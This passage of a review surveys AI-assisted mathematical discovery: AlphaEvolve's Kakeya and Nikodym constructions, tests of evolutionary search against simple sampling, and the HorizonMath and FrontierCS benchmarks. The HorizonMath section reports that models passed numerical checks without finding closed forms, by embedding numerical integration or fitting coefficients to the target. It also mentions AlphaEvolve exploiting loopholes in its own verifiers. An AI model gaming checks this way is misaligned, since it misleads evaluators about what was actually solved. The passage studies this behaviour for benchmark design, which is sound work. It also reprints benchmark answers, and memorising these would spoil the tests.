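The study's most ambitious results concern Kakeya and Nikodym sets. Both are sets of points in finite spaces like those of the cap set problem, with coordinates that run from 0 to *p* − 1 and wrap around at a prime *p*. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. Mathematicians look for the smallest sets of each kind.

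For *p* = 3 in two dimensions, there are nine points and four directions. The smallest Kakeya set has seven points, for example all except (1,2) and (2,1). It contains these four lines:

- (0,0), (0,1), (0,2)
- (0,0), (1,0), (2,0)
- (0,0), (1,1), (2,2)
- (0,1), (1,0), (2,2)

The same seven points form a Nikodym set. Each of them is on one of these lines, while (1,2) is on a line with (1,0) and (1,1), and (2,1) is on a line with (2,0) and (2,2).

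The team wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so it used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found several new Kakeya sets. One has at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points and works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is only in a much smaller term.

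To prove the result for all such primes, the team gave AlphaEvolve's construction to Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, which derived the formula for the construction's size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to translate the proof into Lean. People chose the problem, wrote the verifier and passed the results from one system to the next.

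The formal proof shows that the result is correct, but it is not easy to learn from. In an online discussion among Lean users, Kim Morrison noticed many steps that looked redundant. Eric Wieser, whom the paper thanks for his contributions, replied that the aim was to verify the argument rather than explain it.

The full chain worked only for fairly simple proofs, because AlphaProof needed all the mathematics in a proof to be in Lean's mathematical library already. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate size, so the team could not compare it with exact counts. The mathematicians checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand.

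The four-dimensional result was also less new than the team first thought. It had looked like a noticeable improvement, but Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction, and only a more precise estimate of its size was new. The team had not given Bukh and Chao's paper to AlphaEvolve, but Tao says the language model may have absorbed it in training.

### Tao's follow-up on Nikodym sets

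Nikodym sets required more human work. Mathematicians expect even the smallest ones to fill almost the whole space, so the question is how many points one can leave out. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed removing certain algebraic surfaces. Deep Think helped the team analyse this idea, which turned out to be worse than removing points at random, a method Tao calls "an obvious thing to try" in retrospect. But AlphaEvolve's idea led to a method that beat both by combining them, removing randomly chosen quadratic surfaces and then tidying up the result.

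Tao (2025) worked out this combination in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, with proofs written entirely by people. In three dimensions, the random method leaves out about 2*p*² log *p* points, and the new method leaves out about 2.44*p*² log *p*. The paper describes the result as new for fields of non-square order whose characteristic can grow without limit, including fields of ever larger prime order.

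When the number of elements *q* in the field is a perfect square, much better Nikodym sets were already known. In two dimensions, they leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of *q* log *q* points, which is far fewer when *q* is large. The team then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. Nobody could give that hint with certainty on an open problem. With it, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

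## Evolutionary search compared with simple sampling

AlphaEvolve and similar systems add a lot of machinery to a language model, including program databases, separate populations of programs called islands, and rules for choosing which programs to improve. When one of these systems sets a record, it is unclear whether the machinery was necessary, because the model might have found the same answer if it had been asked enough times. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source system, with two much simpler methods. They had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern.

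### Two simple baselines

Independent sampling sends a language model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program it returns, and keeps the best result, so no program influences another.

Conditioned sampling works in rounds of 20 programs. In the first round, the model writes the programs independently. For each program in later rounds, the method randomly picks three programs that ran successfully in the previous round and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten rounds, it starts over from scratch.

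Unlike AlphaEvolve, independent sampling and conditioned sampling don't use scores to choose which programs to build on. Conditioned sampling is as likely to give the model a poor program as a good one, although the model can see which of the three programs it is given scored best. Independent sampling has no settings of its own and conditioned sampling has three, while systems like ShinkaEvolve have tens.

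Gideoni and colleagues chose nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and used ShinkaEvolve as a stand-in for AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper versions. Each method had a language model budget of $20 per problem, enough for ShinkaEvolve to generate 500 to 800 programs. All methods used the same short prompts with minimal mathematical advice. The researchers also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, because it was not competitive with the simple methods at its default settings.

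### Results on nine problems

The table gives each method's best result. The max–min problem is to place 16 points in the plane so that the ratio of the largest distance between two points to the smallest is as small as possible. For this problem, the table lists the square of the ratio.

| Problem | Better is | Numbers in an answer | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
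|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 3 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points in a triangle | Higher | 22 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Max–min distance, 16 points | Lower | 32 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 78 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation | Lower | No fixed limit | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
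| Second autocorrelation | Higher | No fixed limit | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | No fixed limit | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences | Higher | No fixed limit | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 11 per sphere | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and AlphaEvolve on two. Conditioned sampling was about as good as ShinkaEvolve, with four wins, two ties and three losses. Independent sampling was somewhat weaker, losing to ShinkaEvolve on five problems.

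On all four problems where conditioned sampling did as well as AlphaEvolve, the answer is a fixed-length list of at most 78 numbers. AlphaEvolve did better on the other five, where the answer can keep getting longer. Its later result on the second autocorrelation inequality makes that gap much wider than the table shows.

The experiment has several limits. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger than $20 per problem, and its users probably supplied more expert knowledge. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a single run can mislead. When they ran ShinkaEvolve three times on circle packing with the short prompt, only one run reached the 2.63598 in the table. They expect the results to hold at much larger budgets, citing a later study of formal proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars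 per experiment. That study gives their view some support, but writing proofs is a different kind of task from finding constructions.

### Why the kissing number was an exception

The largest gap was on the 11-dimensional kissing number, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres and both simple methods reached 438. Evolutionary search alone cannot explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, did worse than the simple methods, with 402. OpenEvolve, running on different language models, found 348.

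The starting point may matter more. People already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres, so a search that starts there needs to add only one more. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models often write out the spheres' positions directly instead of extending a known arrangement, at least in their first answer. Such a program has to rediscover hundreds of spheres before it can add a new one. The researchers had expected repeated improvement to help with such problems, but conditioned sampling did no better than independent sampling.

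AlphaEvolve's search mode can avoid this problem because each new program starts from the best construction so far. Conditioned sampling passes on programs and their scores, but not the arrangements those programs produced. The phrasing of the task also matters. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people work with AlphaEvolve, uses a plain request for a better kissing-number bound as its example of a problem statement that often doesn't suit the system. A larger budget could also explain part of the gap, since nobody has tested these explanations separately.

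### A better formulation beats a better search

All four methods reached an upper bound of 0.3521 for the uncertainty inequality. The problem is to find the largest constant *C* such that *A*(*f*) × *A*(*f̂*) is at least *C* for every suitable function *f*. Here *A*(*f*) is the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative, and *f̂* is the Fourier transform of *f*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Suitable functions are symmetric about zero, and neither *f* nor *f̂* is positive at zero. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on *C*, so the search is for a function with a small product.

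In 2017, Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger looked at functions of this form:

*f*(*x*) = [α₀*H*₀(*y*) + α₁*H*₄(*y*) + α₂*H*₈(*y*) + α₃*H*₁₂(*y*)] e^(−π*x*²), where *y* = √(2π) *x*

Here *H*₀, *H*₄, *H*₈ and *H*₁₂ are Hermite polynomials, and the α's are weights. Such a function equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is *A*(*f*)². The mathematicians obtained a bound of 0.3523 with the best weights they could find. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and lowered the bound to 0.3521.

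This search space is tiny. Requiring *f*(0) = 0 determines one of the four weights from the other three. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change where *f* is negative, which removes another choice. That leaves only two numbers to search over, so a tie on this problem is almost no evidence about which search method is better.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight weights instead of four, which leaves six free numbers. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the usual convention gives coefficients large enough to cause numerical errors. The leading coefficient of *H*₂₈, the highest polynomial they needed, is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. With the new formulation and the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. The change of formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. People had to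 make that change because the verifier fixed the form of the answer, so none of the systems could have changed it.

The new bound was not a record, because Georgiev and colleagues had already reported 0.3216 with AlphaEvolve. This problem therefore had much more room for improvement than the original formulation allowed.

The researchers also made some search spaces smaller. When they limited the step functions in the minimum overlap problem to ten steps, every method ended at 0.3824 instead of about 0.381. When they limited the radius of each circle in the packing problem to 0.1, every method found the same total. The paper gives this total as 2.514, which is probably a misprint for 2.541, because a simple grid with one extra circle obeys the limit and already reaches 2.541.

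Gideoni and colleagues conclude from these tests that the search space limits how well any of the methods can perform, and that all of them can probably reach that limit with enough money. The evidence for this is good for problems with few numbers to choose. It is much weaker for the kissing number and for sums and differences, where ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods fell well short of values AlphaEvolve had shown to be possible.

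### How much the prompt matters

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the best known total, suggests using circles of different sizes and paying attention to corners and edges, and names the SLSQP routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the short prompt.

Six runs are too few to measure the effect of the prompt. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the expert prompt would succeed by chance one time in five. But the experiment does reveal a flaw in many published comparisons, in which researchers give competing systems different prompts and attribute the difference in results to the search method.

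Giving every system the same expert prompt may not make a comparison fair. ShinkaEvolve's prompt lowered the scores of both simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct their own system's mistakes. But in an earlier version of the study, the team added a function that computes the best radii for given centres, and independent sampling then matched ShinkaEvolve's record within 1,000 samples.

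### Evidence that the search method matters

Other teams have found clear differences between search methods. In a circle-packing test by Lange and colleagues, who developed ShinkaEvolve, generating every new program by changing the starting one gave the worst results. Always building on the best program so far worked well at first but soon stalled. ShinkaEvolve's own rule, which favours programs with high scores and few descendants, gave the best results.

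*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes another open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. When CodeEvolve improves a program, the prompt can include the program's ancestors and a few other programs as inspiration. A language model also rewrites the prompts themselves. The team compared the full system with a plain evolutionary search and with no evolution, where the model receives only the initial prompt and program each time. All three versions used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. In packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. With 26 circles, the plain evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up.

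These results don't contradict those of Gideoni and colleagues as much as they seem to. The approaches that did worst in both tests resemble independent sampling, which also lost to ShinkaEvolve on 26 circles in Gideoni's experiment. Neither team tried conditioned sampling, which came within 0.0001 of ShinkaEvolve in that experiment. Showing the model some earlier programs may therefore provide much of the benefit of evolutionary search, even if the programs aren't carefully selected.

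A matched comparison in *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to favour a better search method even more strongly. The paper's system improves any text that a program can score. Using GPT-5.1, it packed 26 circles with radii totalling 2.63598 after 63 evaluations, at a cost of $3.18. OpenEvolve, using the same model, reached 2.6307 after 200 evaluations, at a cost of $6.85.

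However, optimize_anything also gives the model detailed feedback on each packing, including overlaps, circles that stick out of the square, and a picture. When given only the score, the system reached about 94% of its best result, or roughly 2.48, which is less than the simple grid. The result therefore depended on feedback that people designed for this problem. The comparison also covers only one problem and gives one score for each system at each budget.

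*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests an addition to existing systems that prompts the model to describe the strategy behind each program, groups similar strategies, and regularly points out which ones the search has neglected. Adding SeaEvo to ShinkaEvolve raised the average total radius for 26 circles from 2.520 to 2.630 over three runs of 100 rounds each. It made little difference on the max–min problem, where every method except OpenEvolve averaged between 0.2783 and 0.2785 on the paper's scale. A circle-packing run cost only about $0.70, so these results mainly show which method improves fastest on a small budget.

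The four matched tests all include 26 circles in a square. The table gives the best total for each system.

| Test by | Language model | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Method proposed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues | Gemini 2.5; GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini for OpenEvolve | 2.541 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 |
| Assumpção and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.6245 | 2.61551 | 2.63598 |
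| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 2.6307 | | 2.63598 |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.4887 | 2.5617 | 2.6353 |

The same system can perform very differently across tests. OpenEvolve's best total ranges from 2.489 to 2.631, and it beats ShinkaEvolve in one test but clearly loses to it in another. The model, budget and settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of system. In three of the four tests, the winner was the method that the paper's own researchers proposed. They may have built a better system, but they also know best how to configure it.

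Results also depend on chance. Three runs of CodeEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality reached about 94%, 88% and 89% of AlphaEvolve's score. This spread is wider than the gap between the average scores of CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, so three runs per system are not enough to rank them reliably on that problem.

### What a record says about the system behind it

A record depends on the language model, the search method, the problem formulation and the budget. Measuring how much each contributes requires experiments that change one and keep the others fixed.

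If very different systems stop at the same value, the problem's formulation has probably set the limit. For 32 circles in a square, CodeEvolve reached 2.93957 with five language models, one of which needed extra time. Berthold and colleagues' solver found the same value without a language model. Reaching that value is therefore weak evidence of a model's mathematical ability or a search method's quality, although a system that reaches it more reliably or with fewer resources is still more useful.

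The effects of the model and the budget are often hard to separate. Using the small Qwen model, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve at packing 26 circles after about 900 calls, for roughly $6. With Gemini 2.5, it needed about 400 calls but cost $35. For packing 11 hexagons, Gemini 2.5 produced a better result than Qwen, with a side length of 3.938 instead of 4.028, but that run cost eight times as much. These figures don't show what Qwen could have done with the same budget.

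Before crediting a result to evolutionary search, researchers need to compare the method with simple sampling over repeated runs, using the same model, prompt, search space and budget. Gideoni and colleagues recommend such comparisons for anyone proposing a new method, while they ask those announcing a discovery for a full account of the expert knowledge and setup behind it. A new packing is valid even if a simpler method could have found it, but in that case it doesn't show that the more complicated method is better.

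AlphaEvolve's 593-sphere result is harder to dismiss because none of the systems in these comparisons came close to it. Something about how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve must have made the difference, but without the code or the budget, outsiders can't tell whether it was the search method, the starting point or the amount of computing.

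## HorizonMath: a public suite with automatic checks

With AlphaEvolve, the same team usually chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and ran the system. A benchmark fixes the problems and checks in advance, so many AI systems can attempt them under the same conditions. HorizonMath, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, is a benchmark of mostly unsolved problems. It started with 101 problems and now has 113, including ten that people have already solved. Its verifiers, reference values and records are public.

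### Three kinds of check

According to Wang and colleagues, 59 of the original problems had a reference value that a computer can calculate, 33 had a record to beat, and 9 asked for an object that may not exist.

Most problems of the first kind ask for a closed form, a finite formula built from fractions, roots, constants such as π, and a list of standard functions. For example, the fourth moment of the Airy function, a standard function in physics, is the area under the fourth power of its curve from zero to infinity. This area is 0.0046380…, and its closed form is ln 3/(24π²), or about 1.098612/236.8705, which gives the same first digits. This closed form was already known, but the fifth moment, 0.0013493…, had no known closed form.

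One record to beat is a maximum length of 112 for seven six-mark Golomb rulers that share no distance, which mathematicians call a (7,5) difference triangle set. An answer is seven rows of six whole numbers, with each row increasing from 0. The record comes from a 2026 paper by Shehadeh, Kingsford and Kschischang, who search for such sets with a chip configured for the purpose, so it is a stronger baseline than many of the packing records that AlphaEvolve broke.

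One existence problem in the suite is to find three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10. The verifier lays each square over each of the others and checks that all 100 possible pairs of symbols appear. In order 3, for example, the square with rows 012, 120 and 201 is orthogonal to the one with rows 012, 201 and 120, because laying the first over the second gives 00, 11, 22, 12, 20, 01, 21, 02 and 10, which are all nine possible pairs.

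### Solvability levels and calibration

Wang and colleagues sort the problems into four levels. The counts are from March.

| Level | Description | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Already solved, for calibration | 10 |
| 1 | Probably solvable with known techniques or AI systems expected soon | 23 |
| 2 | Needs a significant new method | 60 |
| 3 | May have no solution of the required form | 8 |

The levels above 0 are guesses. The three Latin squares are at level 1, although nobody knows whether they exist. Level 3 includes a closed form for Euler's constant, 0.57721…, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark, points out that HorizonMath knowingly includes problems that may be unsolvable in the required form. A perfect score may therefore be impossible.

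The ten calibration problems test whether models and the checking code can reproduce established results. In Wang and colleagues' April 2026 dataset, all ten have a numerical reference value, so they don't show how well a model finds constructions that are known to exist. It is also doubtful that two of the ten have been solved. The source note for the first Stieltjes constant cites only its decimal digits. The other problem asks for a number computed from two families of polynomials, and according to its source note, no general formula is known.

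### How the team collected problems

Wang and colleagues used AI search tools to find candidate problems in the research literature and checked them by hand. A problem qualified if it came from real research, its answer was a definite object, a simple program could check that answer, and standard algorithms or numerical optimization could not produce it. Outsiders can also propose problems, but they must supply a verifier or a way to compute the reference value.

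This method produced a large collection quickly, but with some mistakes. In the April dataset, the prompt for one problem gives the volume associated with a knot as about 5.776, while the reference value is 5.693. A model that relied on the prompt would have looked for a formula for the wrong number.

### From generated code to a verdict

The AI system has to write a Python function that returns either a closed-form formula or a construction. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, then screens the formulas and must reject any that use numerical integration, numerical equation solving, sums cut off after many terms, copied digits or coefficients that appear chosen to fit the target. A separate program compares the formula's value with the reference value. For constructions, a verifier written for that problem checks the exact constraints and compares the score with the record, if there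 is one.

The prompt shows at most five significant figures to discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits. If fewer than the usual 20 digits of a reference value are known, the formula has to match only the known ones. One such value, given to only nine digits as 4.15079722, describes how fast the number of paths on a triangular grid grows with their length if a path may never visit the same point twice.

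A formula can match a number to nine digits by coincidence. There are a billion ways to choose three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* up to 1,000, so formulas of the form (*a* + *b*π)/*c* alone will match about eight digits of a typical small number by chance. Matching 20 digits by chance would take about a trillion times as many formulas.

The corresponding problem for the square grid shows that a plausible formula can match many digits and still be wrong. The dataset mentions a conjectured value from a 2016 paper, √((7 + √30261)/26), or 2.638158530341…. It matches the first 11 digits of the reference value, 2.638158530327…, but not the twelfth.

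### Results

Wang and colleagues tested nine models or model setups, normally with one attempt per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Max did best, solving 13 of 113 problems (11.5%). These were 7 calibration problems and 6 of the 103 unsolved ones (5.8%). Six of the nine solved none of the unsolved problems.

| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Unsolved problems solved (of 103) | Numerical matches rejected by the screen |
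|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | At least 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | Not reported |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems, all at level 1: a packing of thin triangles, a bound on Ramsey numbers, and an integral from a calculation about spinors. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved the same three, plus three at level 2: the fifth moment of the Airy function and two formulas for the quality factor of electromagnetic waves, a quantity used in antenna theory. Wang and colleagues report that experts have verified all six solutions.

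The number of solved problems has grown with new models and new problems. In March, the HorizonMath project page credited GPT-5.4 Pro with two new results. The ICML conference version of the study, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, credits the model with three. The third, the spinor integral, was not among the original 101 problems.

### The spinor integral: from a match to a proof

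Spinors are mathematical objects that physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. In a 2024 paper about them, Daisuke Takahashi derived this integral but gave no closed form:

*I*₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ [(1 + √*z*)/(1 + *z*)³] × [2*E*(*z*) − (1 − *z*)*K*(*z*)] d*z*

Here *K* and *E* are complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that also give the period of a pendulum and the circumference of an ellipse. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed this formula:

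*I*₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions. The two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721, which add up to 1.77425. The formula matches the reference value to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues give a derivation that turns this match into a proof:

1. Replace *z* with a new variable, *x* = (1 − √*z*)/(1 + √*z*). A classical identity called Landen's transformation then combines the two elliptic integrals into one, and *I*₀ becomes (8√2/π) times the integral of (1 − *x*²)*E*(1 − *x*²)/(1 + *x*²)³ from 0 to 1.
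2. Write *E* and *K* for their values at 1 − *x*². The derivative of *x*(*E* − *K*)/(1 + *x*²)² is [2(1 − *x*²)*E* + (3*x*² − 1)*K*]/(1 + *x*²)³. The original expression is zero at both ends of the interval, so its derivative integrates to zero. This makes it possible to replace *E* with *K*, and *I*₀ becomes (4√2/π) times the integral of (1 − 3*x*²)*K*/(1 + *x*²)³.
3. Define *F*(*k*) as the integral of *kK*(1 − *x*²)/(*k*² + *x*²) from 0 to 1. Differentiating *F* twice with respect to *k* and setting *k* = 1 gives exactly twice the integral from step 2, so *I*₀ = (2√2/π)*F*″(1).
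4. Known transformations of elliptic integrals show that *F*(*k*) = π*K*(1/(1 + *k*²))/(2√(1 + *k*²)). There is no integral left to evaluate, and differentiating twice gives *I*₀ = 2*E*(1/2) − *K*(1/2)/2.
5. Legendre's relation, 2*E*(1/2)*K*(1/2) − *K*(1/2)² = π/2, turns this into *K*(1/2)/2 + π/(2*K*(1/2)). The known value *K*(1/2) = Γ(1/4)²/(4√π) and the identity Γ(1/4)Γ(3/4) = π√2 then give the proposed formula.

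Every step is an exact identity, so the formula is correct to every digit. The automatic check tested only the final formula, so it would also have accepted a lucky guess.

The formula also looks easier to find given step 4, which can be written as 2*I*₀ = 4*E*(1/2) − *K*(1/2). A standard algorithm called PSLQ finds whole-number relations among a list of numbers, and it could have found this one if someone had thought to include *E*(1/2) and *K*(1/2). Wang and colleagues exclude problems that PSLQ can solve, but PSLQ can solve a problem only if someone guesses the right numbers to include.

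### What the rejected answers show

The screen affects both the scores and which model comes first. It rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro that had passed a numerical test. Under the numerical test alone, the Codex setup would have been credited with solving at least 57 of 113 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro with 51. GPT-5.6 Sol Max, which came first with the screen in place, would have been third with 29.

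A numerical test is easy to pass because the reference value usually comes from a program that evaluates the original integral or series. An AI system can write a similar program and match the value to any number of digits without finding a formula. Many rejected answers did this. One solved an equation numerically by repeating a standard approximation step, another summed an infinite series, and a third contained its own numerical integration routine. These programs may compute the number correctly, but people could already do that. A solution must give a new way to write the number, and comparing digits cannot show whether it does.

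Other rejected answers were numerical fits to the reference value. In the calibration problem on the four-dimensional Watson integral, that value begins 0.30986678. One model added π/104 to a quarter of the value of a standard function, which gives 0.30986672. Wang and colleagues report that this answer passed the initial numerical test, so that test can't always have required 20 matching digits. Some of the 147 rejected answers would probably have failed the full comparison anyway, so the counts overstate how often the screen alone prevented a false success.

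### How far the screen can err

The screen checks whether a formula is a closed form, but mathematicians have no single definition of that term. HorizonMath allows hypergeometric functions, for example, which are defined by infinite series. If a problem defines a number as a series, rewriting that series as a hypergeometric function counts as a restatement, but the same formula can count as a solution if the problem defines the number as an integral. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how the problem is phrased.

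Fitted coefficients are harder still to judge. The instructions for the screen list √30261/26 as a warning sign, although a nearly identical expression appears in the conjecture about paths on a square grid. The conjectured value is a solution of a fairly simple equation, 13*x*⁴ − 7*x*² − 581 = 0, even though it looks arbitrary. The screen could also flag a correct formula because its coefficients are unusual.

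Wang and colleagues call their approach "extremely robust" and report that the screen caught every unacceptable answer. But the screen had accepted only one new closed form when they wrote this, and it has now accepted four. They also acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but valid answers. Experts examine the few accepted solutions, so they have a good chance of catching a wrong acceptance. A wrong rejection is easier to miss because it would be buried among many rejected programs.

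Checking a construction doesn't depend on a language model's judgement in this way. But *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that HorizonMath's soundness depends on handwritten verification code as well as filters, and that this code can also contain mistakes.

### How hard had people tried?

The six solved problems had received different amounts of attention, and there is little evidence of sustained effort on most of them. The spinor integral came from a single recent paper on another subject. The source listed for the Airy problem dates from 1993, but its age alone doesn't show how many people had looked for the fifth moment.

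The thin-triangle problem has a clearer history. The goal is to arrange 128 triangles with fixed slopes, each with an area of 1/256, so that together they cover as little area as possible. Without any overlap they would cover 0.5. The mathematician Uri Keich had an arrangement with an area of 0.11921, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to 0.11481. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.10915, which is 8.44% below Keich's result but only 4.93% below AlphaEvolve's. The March announcement gave the 8.44% figure, while the current paper compares the result with AlphaEvolve's.

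GPT-5.4 Pro found the winning arrangement by writing a program that starts from five patterns, moves blocks of triangles up or down, and keeps any move that reduces the area. This is ordinary numerical optimization, and HorizonMath's selection rules were supposed to exclude problems it could solve. The new arrangement is valid, but the old record was evidently not hard to beat with a well-designed local search.

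The Ramsey problem had the strongest competition. The Ramsey number *R*(*k*, *k*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees a group of *k* who all know each other or a group of *k* who are all strangers. For large *k*, it is at most about 4^*k*, and in 2023 Campos, Griffiths, Morris and Sahasrabudhe became the first to replace 4 with a smaller number. A year later, Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei lowered that number to 3.7992. They also proved that any functions satisfying certain conditions give a valid bound, so an AI system can improve the bound by finding better functions.

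In HorizonMath's version, the new number is 4*e*^(*p*(1)/*e*), where *p* is a polynomial that the system chooses. The prompt gave the polynomial −0.25*x* + 0.033*x*² + 0.08*x*³, and GPT-5.4 Pro added the term −0.0778*x*⁵. The resulting polynomial equals −0.2148 at *x* = 1, which makes the new number 3.6961. The verifier checks that the conditions hold throughout the required range. This finite check can establish a bound for all large *k* only because people had proved the theorem behind it.

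This result improves on recent work by specialists in an active field, but the model optimized within their framework and did not devise a new one. The model had reached 3.7296 in March and later improved on that substantially, so 3.7992 was probably far from the best value the framework could give.

### Public and private verifiers

Publishing the verifiers lets anyone rerun the tests and look for errors. In March, for example, the instructions in the HorizonMath repository included a sample result with the wrong score for a difference basis, a set of marks that must produce every distance up to a limit. The set {0, 1, 2, 6, 9} produces every distance from 1 to 9, so the correct score is 5²/9, or about 2.78. The sample score was 5²/10, or 2.5, which appears to beat AlphaEvolve's record of 2.6390.

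Under the sample's scoring rule, even the set {0, 1} would set a record, with a score of 2. None of the six reported solutions concerns this problem, so the mistake doesn't affect them. But AlphaEvolve found the same kind of loophole in its own verifiers, and readers could notice this one only because the scoring rule was public.

Publishing the suite also lets AI developers tune their systems against the exact checking code. The reference digits and the paper's printed solutions to the spinor, triangle and Ramsey problems may end up in training data. Epoch AI keeps the verifiers for its own open problems private and charges for access, which makes them harder to exploit but also harder for outsiders to check.

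## Suites of optimization tasks with graded scores

HorizonMath gives no credit for a construction that falls just short of a record. Other suites use graded scores, so every improvement raises the score and no single answer counts as the solution. Most tasks in these suites require a program or an engineering design rather than a mathematical object. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* names one such suite, FrontierCS, as an inspiration for HorizonMath.

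### FrontierCS

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 computer science tasks. Experts adapted 107 of them from programming contests, changing each so that a program could do better or worse rather than pass or fail. One task is to pack polyominoes, shapes made of unit squares, into as small a rectangle as possible. In one example, an expert's program filled 87% of the rectangle and GPT-5's filled 47%. The other 49 tasks come from computer science research, in areas such as databases and operating systems. Some of these are variants of the same problem with different limits or goals.

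An expert wrote a reference program for each task. A submission normally scores 0 if it does worse than a trivial program and 100 if it matches the expert's. In December 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro led on the contest tasks, with an average of 29.4 on the first attempt and 52.1 for the best of five attempts. Human experts scored 95.4. Claude Opus 4.5 led on the research tasks, also with 29.4.

This gap overstates how far behind the models were, because they had to submit a program without running it first, and reviewers accepted a contest task only if the expert's program was much better than the best model's. A small hint could also raise a model's score. GPT-5's polyomino programs were invalid in about 30% of attempts and otherwise scored between 20 and 70. After the researchers told it to store the rectangle as a two-dimensional array, it scored 80 to 85 in nearly 80% of attempts.

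More recent systems let the model test its programs and try again. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps notes on all its earlier experiments. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it beat the strongest competing search method by 6.13 points, or 16.3%, on a random sample of 49 contest tasks, which implies an average score of about 44. This score isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 29.4 because the sample was different and the system made repeated attempts.

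### What a score of 100 means

In one FrontierCS task, a program must find a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. In each query, it can submit any list of 1,000 numbers and learn how many are in the right position. A simple strategy needs about 10,000 queries, and the expert's strategy needs about 6,000. A program that finds the ordering with *Q* queries scores 100 × (10,000 − *Q*)/(10,000 − 6,000), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

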